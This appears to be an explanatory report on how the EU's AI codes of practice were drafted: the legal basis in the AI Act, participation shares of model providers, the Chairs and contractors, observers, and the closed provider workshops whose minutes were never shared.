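# Who shapes AI codes of practice: participation shares, observers and model providers in consultative drafting

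## What is an AI code of practice, and how is one drafted?

An AI code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out one accepted way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. A code fills in details that the Act leaves open. For instance, the Act requires the makers of the most powerful AI models to assess and mitigate serious risks, but doesn't specify which tests they should run, how often, or what they should write down.

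The EU has two AI codes of practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or GPAI code, was published on 10 July 2025 and covers companies that develop large, versatile models. A second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, followed in June 2026. Small groups of experts appointed by the European Commission (the EU's executive) wrote both codes after hearing from many more companies, academics, campaign groups and public bodies. The companies whose duties the GPAI code sets out were a small minority of its roughly 1,000 participants, and nobody in the process had a vote.

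### The duties behind the GPAI code

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that organises the drafting of codes and supervises general-purpose AI models. It opened work on the first code on 30 July 2024 by inviting participants through its *Call for Expression of Interest*, which also explains the main legal terms. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that developers can build into many different products. The AI Office's rule of thumb in 2024 was a model with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and a large body of training data. A model provider is a company or other organisation that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A downstream provider is a firm that builds its own product on somebody else's model. The GPAI code does not address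 downstream providers' own duties, but they have a stake in it because some of the information that model providers must share goes to them.

Article 53 of the Act covers every model provider. The official consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, lists four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office and national authorities. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is classed as having "systemic risk".

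Article 55 adds duties for that class, which is meant to capture the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs to it if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

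All these duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Enforcement with fines started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

The EU usually turns broad duties like these into working instructions through a harmonised standard, a technical document from the European standards bodies. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming that it complies, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. No harmonised standard for GPAI models existed when the duties began to apply. Article 53(4) therefore lets model providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until one appears, and Article 55(2) does the same for models with systemic risk. A code is weaker than a standard. It helps a company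 argue that it complies, but the Commission can still reject the argument.

### Who may "participate" and who may "support"

*Article 56* sets out the rules for drawing up a code in little detail, and only paragraph 3 covers who takes part. Under that paragraph, the AI Office "may invite all providers of general-purpose AI models", along with the relevant national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice". It also provides that campaign groups, businesses, academics and others with a stake in the code, including downstream providers and independent experts, "may support the process".

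On a plain reading, the Act treats model providers and national authorities as the participants and everyone else as support. Recital 116 in the preamble supports this reading, since all model providers "could be invited to participate", while the AI Office could consult civil society "where appropriate". The history is also consistent with it. Neither the Council of member states nor the European Parliament had included codes of practice in its version of the bill. Negotiators added them during the closed final negotiations, shortly after France, Germany and Italy had circulated an informal paper opposing binding rules for these models and proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

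However, the two verbs do not entitle model providers to an invitation, let alone a share of the drafting, because both sentences say "may". Paragraph 4 of the same article also directs the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, to aim for codes that take account of the "needs and interests of all interested parties, including affected persons". A code negotiated only between the regulator and companies would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

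The AI Office quoted the distinction in its call but largely set it aside. It invited model providers, downstream providers, trade associations, campaign groups, rightsholders' organisations and academics into a single assembly, the plenary, where all had the same opportunity to comment. The main remaining difference was that model providers, as the code's "main addressees", also had their own workshops with the drafters.

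### From the call to the final text

Participation was unpaid, and applicants had until 25 August 2024 to respond to the call. The AI Office checked whether each applicant was eligible. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Campaign groups and rightsholders' bodies needed a presence there and had to show that they represented a wider group. Academics from anywhere could join as individuals if they could show relevant expertise.

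A public consultation ran alongside the call, with targeted questions on the code's subject matter, and was open to people who did not want to join the plenary. It received more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's account of the process as of March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft drew mainly on those responses. The plenary held its first meeting on 30 September 2024. It took place online, as did almost all later meetings.

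Participants could choose among four working groups and join as many as they liked:

- Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, the Article 53 duties.
- Working Group 2 dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks.
- Working Group 3 dealt with technical measures to reduce those risks, including cybersecurity.
- Working Group 4 dealt with risk management and governance inside the companies.

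Three of the four groups, in other words, worked on obligations that only a handful of companies would ever bear.

Each group had a Chair and Vice-Chairs (13 people across all groups, here called the Chairs). The AI Office chose them from academics and other independent experts who had volunteered, based on their subject knowledge, independence and ability to run a process of this size. They had to declare their interests and could have no financial or other stake that might affect their impartiality. Like the participants, they were unpaid.

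The Chairs wrote the code. The call describes their main task as synthesising participants' submissions and moderating discussion, but it also has them developing the first draft and revising it after each round. Participants could speak in working group meetings or send written comments, normally within two weeks. The call contains no voting rule and no procedure for a participant, or a whole group of participants, to block a passage. Participants were to "aim to find common ground", and the finished code was to reflect their submissions "as far as possible", provided that it still put the Act into practice convincingly. The Chairs therefore had to decide how far to reflect each submission when two conflicted.

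The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening plenary, and the second on 19 December. The round that followed the second draft was fairly typical. The AI Office opened a survey for written comments the day the draft was published. The working groups met in the week of 13 January 2025. A week later the model providers had their workshops, and the Chairs met the AI Board's subgroup on GPAI. The round was summed up at a plenary on 27 January. The Chairs then took six weeks to produce the third draft, published on 11 March.

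The first draft of the code ran to 36 pages and the second to 66. The third had four parts, with two commitments for all model providers and sixteen for providers of models with systemic risk. In their opening statement to that draft, reproduced in dig.watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chairs invited written feedback by 30 March from working group participants and observers. Observers were public bodies from inside and outside Europe that work on the risks of these models and that the AI Office had asked to follow the plenary.

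The Chairs delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. It has three separately authored chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Commission published no drafts in the four months between the third draft and the final text, so outsiders comparing the two can see that wording changed, but not at which step.

The AI Office did more than its official role of "facilitating" the drafting. It chose the Chairs, decided who was eligible, organised and documented the meetings, and supplied the proposal from which Working Group 2 was to start its list of systemic risks. It reserved one task for itself, the template for the public summary of training data. In the second draft, it added a note suggesting that some of the material on what counts as a systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines instead of the code. The AI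 Board had a smaller role during drafting. Member states followed the work and commented through the Board, and their formal role came once the text was finished.

The call also gave only model providers the opportunity to say, at a closing plenary, whether they expected to use the code. This was short of a veto, but a voluntary code achieves little if the providers it addresses decline to sign it, as everyone drafting it knew.

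### Assessment, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

A finished code has little legal value until the authorities find it adequate, meaning that it covers the duties it is supposed to cover. They found the GPAI code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. The European Commission lists its own opinion and a separate assessment by the AI Board, both from that date.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office and the AI Board both assessed a code, and the Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, a binding executive measure on which a committee of member states votes. Approval would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU, though it was never entirely clear what that would have meant for a company that had refused to sign. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament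 and of the Council* (2026), replaced the whole paragraph of the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and removed approval by implementing act. The Commission now makes the assessment itself, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes the result.

The legislators said a formal act to approve codes was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although no approval procedure remains. Recital 41 of the Omnibus addresses this by explaining that providers should be able to rely on a code once it has been assessed as adequate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* shows the deleted approval sentence below the new text of Article 56(6), so readers could mistake it for current law.

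The Omnibus did not change paragraph 3, so the wording on who may "participate" and who may "support" is the same as when drafting began. It also kept the fallback in paragraph 9, under which the Commission could have imposed common rules by implementing act if a code had not been ready by 2 August 2025 or had proved inadequate. Model providers therefore had a reason to want a code they could accept, because the likely alternative was binding rules from the Commission.

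### What a company gains by signing

A model provider joins the code by sending the AI Office a form signed by a senior executive. It can join or withdraw at any time. It may also leave out whole chapters, as xAI did when it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but it then loses the benefit of the code for the duties the omitted chapters cover.

The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission explains in its guidance on signing that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". For the first year, the AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Act also allows the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

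A company that does not sign the code breaks no rule, but it has the same legal duties as a signatory and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. In practice, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the code. The company can also expect more requests for information, and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate its models, throughout each model's life.

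Because of the gap analysis, a provider that rejects the code may still have to explain, measure by measure, where its practices differ from it. Even companies that had no intention of signing therefore had reason to contest the exact wording. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years, and signatories will be asked to sign any updated version.

### The marking code

The second code rests on Article 50 of the Act. Under Article 50(2), providers of generative AI systems must mark their output so that machines can detect it, and under Article 50(4), those who use such systems professionally must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Article 50(7) provides for codes to help with both. The code therefore concerns a wider and more mixed group than the GPAI model providers, including media organisations and other users of AI tools. The AI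 Office launched the process in September 2025, and drafting began that November in two working groups, one for marking and one for labelling. The AI Office used the same method as before. Six appointed experts wrote the text over three rounds of consultation, with over 187 participants according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Chairs presented their second draft to the AI Board in March 2026, and the Commission published the final code on 10 June. Both the Commission and the Board found it adequate on 9 July, less than three weeks before the Omnibus changed the procedure. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December to mark their output. Signing works much as it does for the GPAI code, except that a company can choose between the two sections but not between individual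 commitments within them, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

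## Who took part in drafting the EU codes, and in what shares?

One published estimate puts model providers at about 4% of those who took part in drafting the GPAI code. A count of organisations puts their share at about 8%. The Commission's announcements give totals with no breakdown by type of participant, so both figures depend on outside sources that have a stake in the argument.

### How many took part

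The earliest total is a count of applications from 6 September 2024, when the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024) reported expressions of interest from almost 1,000 "organisations and individuals worldwide". The Commission was still checking which applicants were eligible. Just over three weeks later, the opening plenary, which was open only to eligible applicants, drew nearly 1,000 attendees, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

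These two numbers are similar but probably measure different things. An organisation that applied once could name several representatives for the different working groups, so attendance could have stayed near 1,000 even if the AI Office rejected many applicants. The announcements don't give the number of rejections.

The total then stayed the same for months. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) gave it as "around 1000 stakeholders", including member state representatives and observers, and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) repeated the wording.

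The European Commission gave two totals for participation on 10 July 2025, the day the code was published. Its press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), mentioned input from "over 1,000 stakeholders". The AI Office's closing message to participants, reproduced by the picture agency association CEPIC in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gave "1400+". Both can be true, but it is unclear where the extra 400 came from, because the open call had closed in August 2024. Organisations may have added representatives, the AI Office may have counted people who came only to later workshops, or someone may have added the 427 responses to the public consultation to the original thousand or so, which would count many participants twice. These are guesses, since the AI Office didn't define "stakeholder" in its message.

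### Who sent written comments

Written comments are easier to interpret than attendance. The public consultation of summer 2024 received 427 submissions, which the Commission usually rounds to 430. The AI Office presented early results at the opening plenary, and CEPIC (2024) published a summary with the respondents by category:

| Category | Share of respondents | Approximate number, calculated from 427 |
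|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32% | 137 |
| Rightsholders | 25% | 107 |
| Civil society | 16% | 68 |
| Academia | 13% | 56 |
| Everyone else | 14% (the remainder) | 60 |

CEPIC lobbies for rightsholders, but it had no obvious reason to distort figures that hundreds of other people had just seen. However, its article also mentions "over 1,000 written submissions", presumably because CEPIC confused submissions with applicants.

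Industry was the largest group in the consultation, with twice as many respondents as civil society. This category combines model providers with every other kind of business, so it gives only an upper limit on the providers' share. Many of the businesses were small, and at least half of all respondents represented start-ups or organisations with fewer than 49 employees.

After the consultation, only participants and observers could comment. The Chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to their opening statement to the third draft. The closing message gives more than 1,600 "feedback responses" over three drafts. That would leave over 900 for the third, more than two and a half times as many as in either earlier round, with less than three weeks to reply. It seems more likely that the AI Office changed what it counted, for example by treating separate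 forms on separate chapters as separate responses.

The 354 is the most informative of these numbers because each stakeholder could submit only one answer on the first draft. For an organisation, a single "Point of Contact" had to merge the views of all its representatives, so some 354 organisations and individuals gave written feedback on that draft. The number of model providers among them is unknown. The European Commission asked respondents for their category on its feedback form but promised to keep the answers confidential, and the announcements give only totals.

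Everyone who filled in that form could write up to 2,000 characters per answer on transparency and copyright, and up to 500 on systemic risk. The transparency part also had five questions only for model providers, including which documentation items would cost them most and which they would prefer not to make public.

### The providers' share

The 4% figure comes from an article by Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess for the IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, published shortly after the first draft appeared. They put model providers at "around 4% of all stakeholders" and the total at around 1,000, which implies about 40 providers. They cite no source for the percentage. Both work at the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, and they argued in the article that providers should have a larger role.

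The second estimate uses figures from the opposing side of the debate. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl, reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. It also cites a reported list of the companies invited to the provider workshops, on which 15 US companies made up "nearly half". The full list must therefore have had a little over 30 names, or about 8% of the number of approved organisations. The investigation doesn't state this percentage, but it mentions "the other 350 organisations", which fits if "nearly 400" means about 380.

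| Unit | Model providers | Total | Share | Where the share comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, autumn 2024 | about 40 | around 1,000 | 4% | Stated by Padova and Thess for the IAPP; the 40 is calculated |
| Organisations | a little over 30 | nearly 400 | about 8% | Calculated from the figures of Corporate Europe Observatory |
| Stakeholders at the end | about 40, if the number held steady | more than 1,400 | just under 3% | Calculated from the 4% and the total in the message that CEPIC reproduced |
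| Meetings | at least 4 rounds of provider workshops | 22, including 18 open meetings | about 18% | Calculated from the timeline of the European Commission and the same message |

Rounding explains part of the gap between the two estimates of the number of providers (40 and a little over 30), since anything from 35 to 45 in 1,000 is about 4%. Padova and Thess may also have counted individual representatives, or firms that spoke for providers. Combining the estimates puts the providers' share between about 2% (30 in 1,400) and 10% (40 in 400).

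The last row of the table measures access to meetings, while the other rows count participants. Providers could attend the 18 working group meetings and plenaries like everyone else, but they also had at least four rounds of workshops with the Chairs without the other participants. The 18% is rough because a round of workshops isn't exactly equivalent to a plenary, but it shows how much a "participation share" can change when it measures access instead of headcount.

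Providers could not realistically have made up close to half of the plenary, because there are so few of them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which has signed one chapter. Even if all 22 had taken part, they would have been about 2% of a plenary of 1,000. Signing the code was separate from taking part in drafting it, however. Corporate Europe Observatory names eleven of the companies invited to the workshops, and six of them have signed: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Meta, Apple, Hugging Face, SoftBank and Silo AI have not.

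In the three working groups on systemic risk, the companies facing the duties made up an even smaller share of participants. The Chairs assumed in the third draft that only "a small number" of providers would have models with systemic risk. If the 4% figure for all providers is right, these companies' share must have been lower, but no count has been published from which to calculate it.

### Who counted as a provider?

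All these shares assume a clear line between model providers and everyone else. The first-draft feedback form shows how blurred it was. Respondents placed themselves in one of eleven categories:

- **Business:** providers of general-purpose AI models, downstream providers, and other industry organisations.
- **Other organisations:** civil society organisations, rightsholder organisations, other organisations with relevant expertise, and other stakeholder organisations.
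- **Individuals:** academics and other independent experts, both in a personal capacity.
- **Public bodies:** EU member state representatives, and European or international observers.

Each of the three business categories also covered those "acting on behalf of" such companies. A consultancy or law firm working for a model provider could therefore tick the provider box without having its own model, which would inflate the provider count. A trade association with model providers among its members could reasonably tick "other industry organisation", which would understate how well providers were represented.

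Large technology companies fit more than one category. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each develop models, distribute models made by others and build products on models, but each had to choose a single label. The form mentions Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google Vertex AI as channels through which models reach customers.

The provider percentages probably understate how many plenary participants shared the providers' interests. But businesses can't all be counted as one bloc. Downstream providers depend on the documentation that model providers must hand over, so they have reason to want stricter transparency rules in the code. Many rightsholders are also businesses, and they were among the model providers' main opponents on copyright.

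The eligibility rules also affected the counts, since they let some groups join individually and others only through a representative body. Under the European AI Office's call, a company that had built a product on somebody else's model could join in its own right if it could show a link to the EU market. A planned link was enough if the company had taken "genuine steps", such as starting to set up an EU office. A single publisher could not join on its own as a rightsholder, and the Office advised it to work through an association. The total of nearly 400 therefore counts the European Writers' Council and a software firm as one seat each, although the Council represents many more people with a stake.

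Model providers assessed for themselves whether they met the legal definition and submitted evidence. This self-assessment also gave them access to the workshops. All organisations had to be on the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists. Campaign groups with no presence in the EU could not join as civil society organisations, but their staff experts could apply as individuals from any country. The AI Office would then have counted them as independent experts rather than civil society. Academics also took part in a personal capacity, so the categories do not record who employed or funded them.

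### Were the Chairs "academically skewed"?

Padova and Thess also objected to the 13 people who did the drafting, calling the Chairs "academically skewed" and fearing that practical experience would count for too little. The Commission had published short biographies of all 13 in September 2024, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced, so readers can check that description.

By main post, the claim holds up. Nine of the 13 worked or studied at universities:

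- Four were professors: Alexander Peukert, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio.
- Two were doctoral candidates, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Anka Reuel, and one, Marta Ziosi, was a postdoctoral researcher.
- Rishi Bommasani worked at a Stanford research centre, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was a fellow there.

A tenth person, Nuria Oliver, directed a research foundation in Alicante. The remaining three were Daniel Privitera, head of an AI policy non-profit in Berlin; Alexander Zacherl, an independent systems designer; and Markus Anderljung, whose biography lists a think-tank fellowship.

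At least four of the 13 had worked in business earlier in their careers. Zacherl had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco, Anderljung had been a consultant at EY, and Oliver had spent part of her research career in industry. Only Zacherl's biography lists a developer of large AI models. He and Rajkumar had also helped to build the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which gave them practical experience that Working Group 2 needed.

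Padova and Thess still have a point about one gap, since none of the biographies mentions running compliance or risk management inside a company that develops models, although that was the whole subject of Working Group 4.

The selection rules made an outcome like this likely. The work was unpaid and took time every week for about eight months, and anyone on a model provider's payroll would have failed the independence test. A panel with more current industry experience would have needed a different rule on conflicts of interest. Padova and Thess don't propose one, but ask that the Chairs give particular weight to contributions with a practical background.

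The Chairs were also less European than their nationalities suggest. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, reported that the experts came from the EU, the US and Canada. The biographies give an EU country for ten of them, but seven of the 13 held posts at universities in North America or the UK, including three at Stanford.

The marking code's six experts had a clearer division of labour. The Chairs of the marking group had more technical backgrounds, and those of the labelling group came from media studies and law, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice*.

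### The contractors

Consultants also worked on the GPAI code, although they don't appear in any of the published categories. The AI Office hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the Brussels think tank CEPS to support the process. The call described the contractors' work as logistical and administrative, but this included "consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium also reviewed or summarised written comments before they were used in the drafting.

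Critics on both sides disliked the arrangement. Padova and Thess warned that it would be "problematic" if consultants screened submissions and drew conclusions from them. Corporate Europe Observatory was more worried about the consultants' other clients. Wavestone had a contract with Microsoft to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant. Accenture, a business partner of several model providers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's paying corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

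These ties don't prove that anyone slanted a summary, and the investigation gives no example of a comment being lost or softened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, told them that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Wavestone declined to say what tasks the consortium had carried out, and the Commission had not replied by publication.

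### Observers and member states

The observers for the GPAI code were public bodies that work on AI risk and that the AI Office had asked to follow the plenary. The Office's announcements don't name these bodies or give their number.

In practice, observer status restricted participation very little. Observers could follow the plenary, and the feedback form had a category for them from the first draft on, so their written comments reached the Chairs in the same way as everyone else's. Observers in a standards body typically can't vote, but this process had no voting. The provider workshops were closed to observers and to most other participants.

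Member states had a stronger position. Their representatives also took part in the plenary, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* noted, and had their own box on the feedback form. In addition, the Chairs went to them. On 27 November 2024 the Chairs presented the first draft to national experts from all 27 countries in an AI Board group on general-purpose AI, and on 10 December they outlined their work to the Board itself. After the third draft, the AI Office offered member states workshops of their own. Observers had no such channel, nor any part in assessing the finished code, which was the Board's job. (The Chairs also briefed a working group of the European Parliament on 11 December, but the Parliament had no formal role in the code.)

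The Commission's figure of "around 1000" participants includes both officials and observers. Even if there were 100 of them, excluding them would raise the model providers' share only from 4% to about 4.4%. One representative per member state would have made up less than 3% of the total, a smaller share than that of the model providers.

In the marking code, the AI Office used "observer" differently, for European and international organisations that "did not meet the eligibility criteria of the call" but had useful expertise, according to the European Commission's page about the code. Observer status let these organisations in despite the AI Office's own entry rules, and once admitted they seem to have had the same access as ordinary participants. They could attend the plenaries, working group meetings and technical workshops, and the survey on the second draft, which the European Commission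 published in March 2026, was open to "participants and observers".

### How the marking code compares

The marking code was a smaller exercise, but how much smaller is uncertain, because the European Commission has used the number 187 for two different things. Its questions and answers on the finished code give "over 187 participants", including member states and observers. In the first draft, which the Commission published in December 2025, 187 is the number of written submissions to the consultation, and the participants number "hundreds". The later figure may well be a mistake, since the first draft is closer to the event and distinguishes submissions from participants. If so, 187 should be compared with the 427 consultation responses on the GPAI code, not with its 1,000 participants.

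The mix of participants also differed. The European Commission's call, *Code of Practice on transparent generative AI systems* (2025), closed on 9 October 2025. Participants included providers of generative AI systems, developers of marking and detection techniques, civil society organisations, academics, and organisations with expertise in transparency and very large online platforms. The Commission's description includes only associations of deployers, the professional users who must label deepfakes. A broadcaster or publisher would therefore normally have had to take part through its trade body. The GPAI code had placed this restriction on rightsholders but not on companies using AI models.

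The marking code also has far more potential signatories than the GPAI code. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, compared with 22 for all or part of the GPAI code. Regulated companies could therefore plausibly have made up a large share of the participants in the drafting, although the Commission's summaries of the process give no shares.

The Commission was more open about participants' names for the second code. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) included a downloadable participant list and minutes after the first meetings in November 2025. The Commission's page on the code now links to a full list of participants in both working groups.

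For the GPAI code, the call said only that names "might be made publicly available". The Commission's page on the process linked to a document on the "professional organisations" taking part, but the announcements did not break participants down by category, give the number of model providers, or name the individual experts or observers. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of individual participants and not received one. During the online meetings, she wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked the people up afterwards to identify possible allies.

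## What happened in the workshops for model providers?

In every drafting round of the GPAI code, model providers met the Chairs in workshops that most other participants could not attend. The AI Office promised everyone minutes of these meetings, but campaigners report that it never sent them. The format of the workshops is well documented, but there is almost no public record of what the companies said.

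### The format

The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, about three weeks after the opening plenary. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) describes a plan for an opening session with all four working groups, followed by one part on systemic risk and another on transparency and copyright. The Chairs would lead the discussion with guiding questions, some based on providers' recent responses to the public consultation. Under this plan, the Chairs would set the agenda and could press companies on their own submissions.

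Bertuzzi (2024), in *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice*, named OpenAI, Google and Meta among the just over 30 invitees to what he called a "closed-door" event. The discussion followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office was to write "high-level" minutes for all plenary participants. Even complete minutes would probably have shown only that some providers objected to a measure, not which ones.

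The AI Office at first leaned towards drafting the whole code in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Jimmy Farrell of the European think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the result "could be seen as a compromise". Civil society took part, though the AI Act did not require it, and model providers got direct access to the drafters.

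Industry had asked for something close to these workshops. *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024), a paper from the technology trade association CCIA, recommended "foreseeable rounds of exchanges" between the AI Office and providers, with enough time between rounds for companies to coordinate internally. It also wanted each group's degree of participation to reflect its role. The workshops met much of the first request but only part of the second, since everyone else could still comment on every draft.

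### Who had the last word in each round

The order of the meetings mattered, as did who could attend. The dates below come from the Commission's notices and timeline, except those for the last provider workshop, which come from a timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

| Stage | Working group meetings | Written comments due | Provider workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | None on a text | Public consultation, summer 2024 | 23 October 2024 |
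| First draft, 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November | Normally within two weeks | Before the second draft; exact date unclear |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January 2025 | 15 January | Week of 20 January |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | 30 March | Week of 24 March |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | None | None | Between 30 June and 3 July |

The European Commission described the first draft as based on the public consultation and the October workshop with providers. The working groups only began discussing the draft four days after it was published. Other participants could write to the AI Office over the summer and attend the opening plenary, but only the providers had their own session with the Chairs on the content of the code before a draft existed.

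In January, written comments closed on the 15th and the provider workshops took place the following week. Nobody could have answered the companies' points in that round's written feedback, even if the AI Office had circulated minutes the morning after the workshops. The next opportunity was the plenary on 27 January. The March schedule was slightly better because comments stayed open until the Sunday after the workshops, which would have given people a few days to respond if they had minutes promptly.

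There may be an innocent reason for this order. The Chairs may have wanted to read other participants' criticisms first so that they could put them to the companies in a workshop at the end of the round. Without the minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the Chairs did this or mainly listened to the companies' objections.

### Where are the minutes?

The AI Office promised in October 2024 to share minutes of the workshops. The European Commission repeated the promise in December in the notice on the second draft, writing that minutes "were taken and will be shared with all plenary participants". By March 2025, the Commission was less specific, writing on its page about the process that the AI Office "is ensuring transparency into these discussions".

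On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported, citing unnamed sources, that participants had not received the minutes. In Kroet's Euronews article, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". He didn't mention the minutes in the remarks Kroet quoted. His claim about channels is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, which had offered providers workshops "in addition to" the discussions open to everyone. The claim is true only if he meant the plenary, the working groups and the feedback forms.

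Minutes of at least some workshops exist. In December 2025, the researcher Mateus Carvalho used AsktheEU, a website that publishes requests for EU documents and the replies, to ask the Commission for documents on who had taken part in the drafting and what they had contributed. The Commission responded in February 2026 by listing the types of document it held and asking him to narrow his request to 15 of them. Carvalho's answer, which follows that list, includes "Minutes of workshops: 5 documents". If each document covers one round, the five could be for the October, autumn, January and March provider workshops plus one more, perhaps the summer workshop or the one for civil society. This is a guess, because the entry mentions only "workshops".

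Carvalho objected to the limit of 15, but offered to accept only the five sets of minutes from his first group of documents. The Commission later sent him 17 attachments across three messages. Its covering notes don't list the contents, so they don't show whether the minutes were included. Even if they were, a release in 2026 would have come too late for anyone to respond before the Chairs finished the code.

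We have to infer what providers raised in the workshops from what they argued elsewhere. At the opening plenary, according to CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, other participants wanted model providers to disclose data sources such as licensed and scraped content, while providers were less willing to share information about open datasets. The two sides also disagreed on strict risk measures such as third-party audits. By the second draft, companies were calling some obligations unfeasible or beyond the scope of the Act, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

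Copyright was probably the most heated subject. An anonymous representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Companies very likely made the same arguments to the Chairs in the workshops. They may also have made concessions there, or admitted that some measures were easier than their position papers suggested, but an outsider can't reconstruct that from public lobbying.

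### What other participants could do

The working group meetings took place online. According to the European Commission, participants in the November 2024 meetings could give verbal feedback, put questions to the Chairs and answer the Chairs' questions through interactive polls. Corporate Europe Observatory described much tighter limits. Participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where others can upvote them, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. Sources said that "controversial questions would sometimes be side-stepped". Participants could not comment during the meetings or unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said there was no chat either, only emojis for reacting to speakers.

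The two accounts are compatible, because a few people could apply to speak. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports ten preselected speakers per meeting. There were five working group meetings in January 2025, one for each systemic-risk group and two for transparency and copyright, so the whole round had about 50 speaking slots for around 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the deadline to request a slot on a document sometimes passed before the AI Office had shared the document.

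Up-voting favoured larger groups, since a question with many supporters was more likely to reach the Chairs. To benefit from this, a group had to find its allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, who had written down names from her screen, told the campaigners that "if you don't know who is part of the group, you cannot coordinate". The documents that Carvalho requested through AsktheEU include a "list of all participants", so the Commission apparently had the list Pfister Fetz wanted, at least by 2026.

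Everyone could submit written comments, which were probably the better channel for a detailed argument, but the deadlines were short. The comment period for the second draft ran over Christmas and the New Year. The third draft came out about three weeks later than the AI Office had planned and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, without warning. Participants then had 19 days to comment. The European Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". Companies faced the same deadlines, but large companies had more staff to meet them, while many campaign groups relied on one or two people to follow the entire process.

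Fewer participants wrote in as the drafting went on. Carvalho's request on AsktheEU gives approximate numbers of responses on five feedback forms:

- First draft: 354.
- Second draft: 229 on the general form and 150 on the one for Working Group 2.
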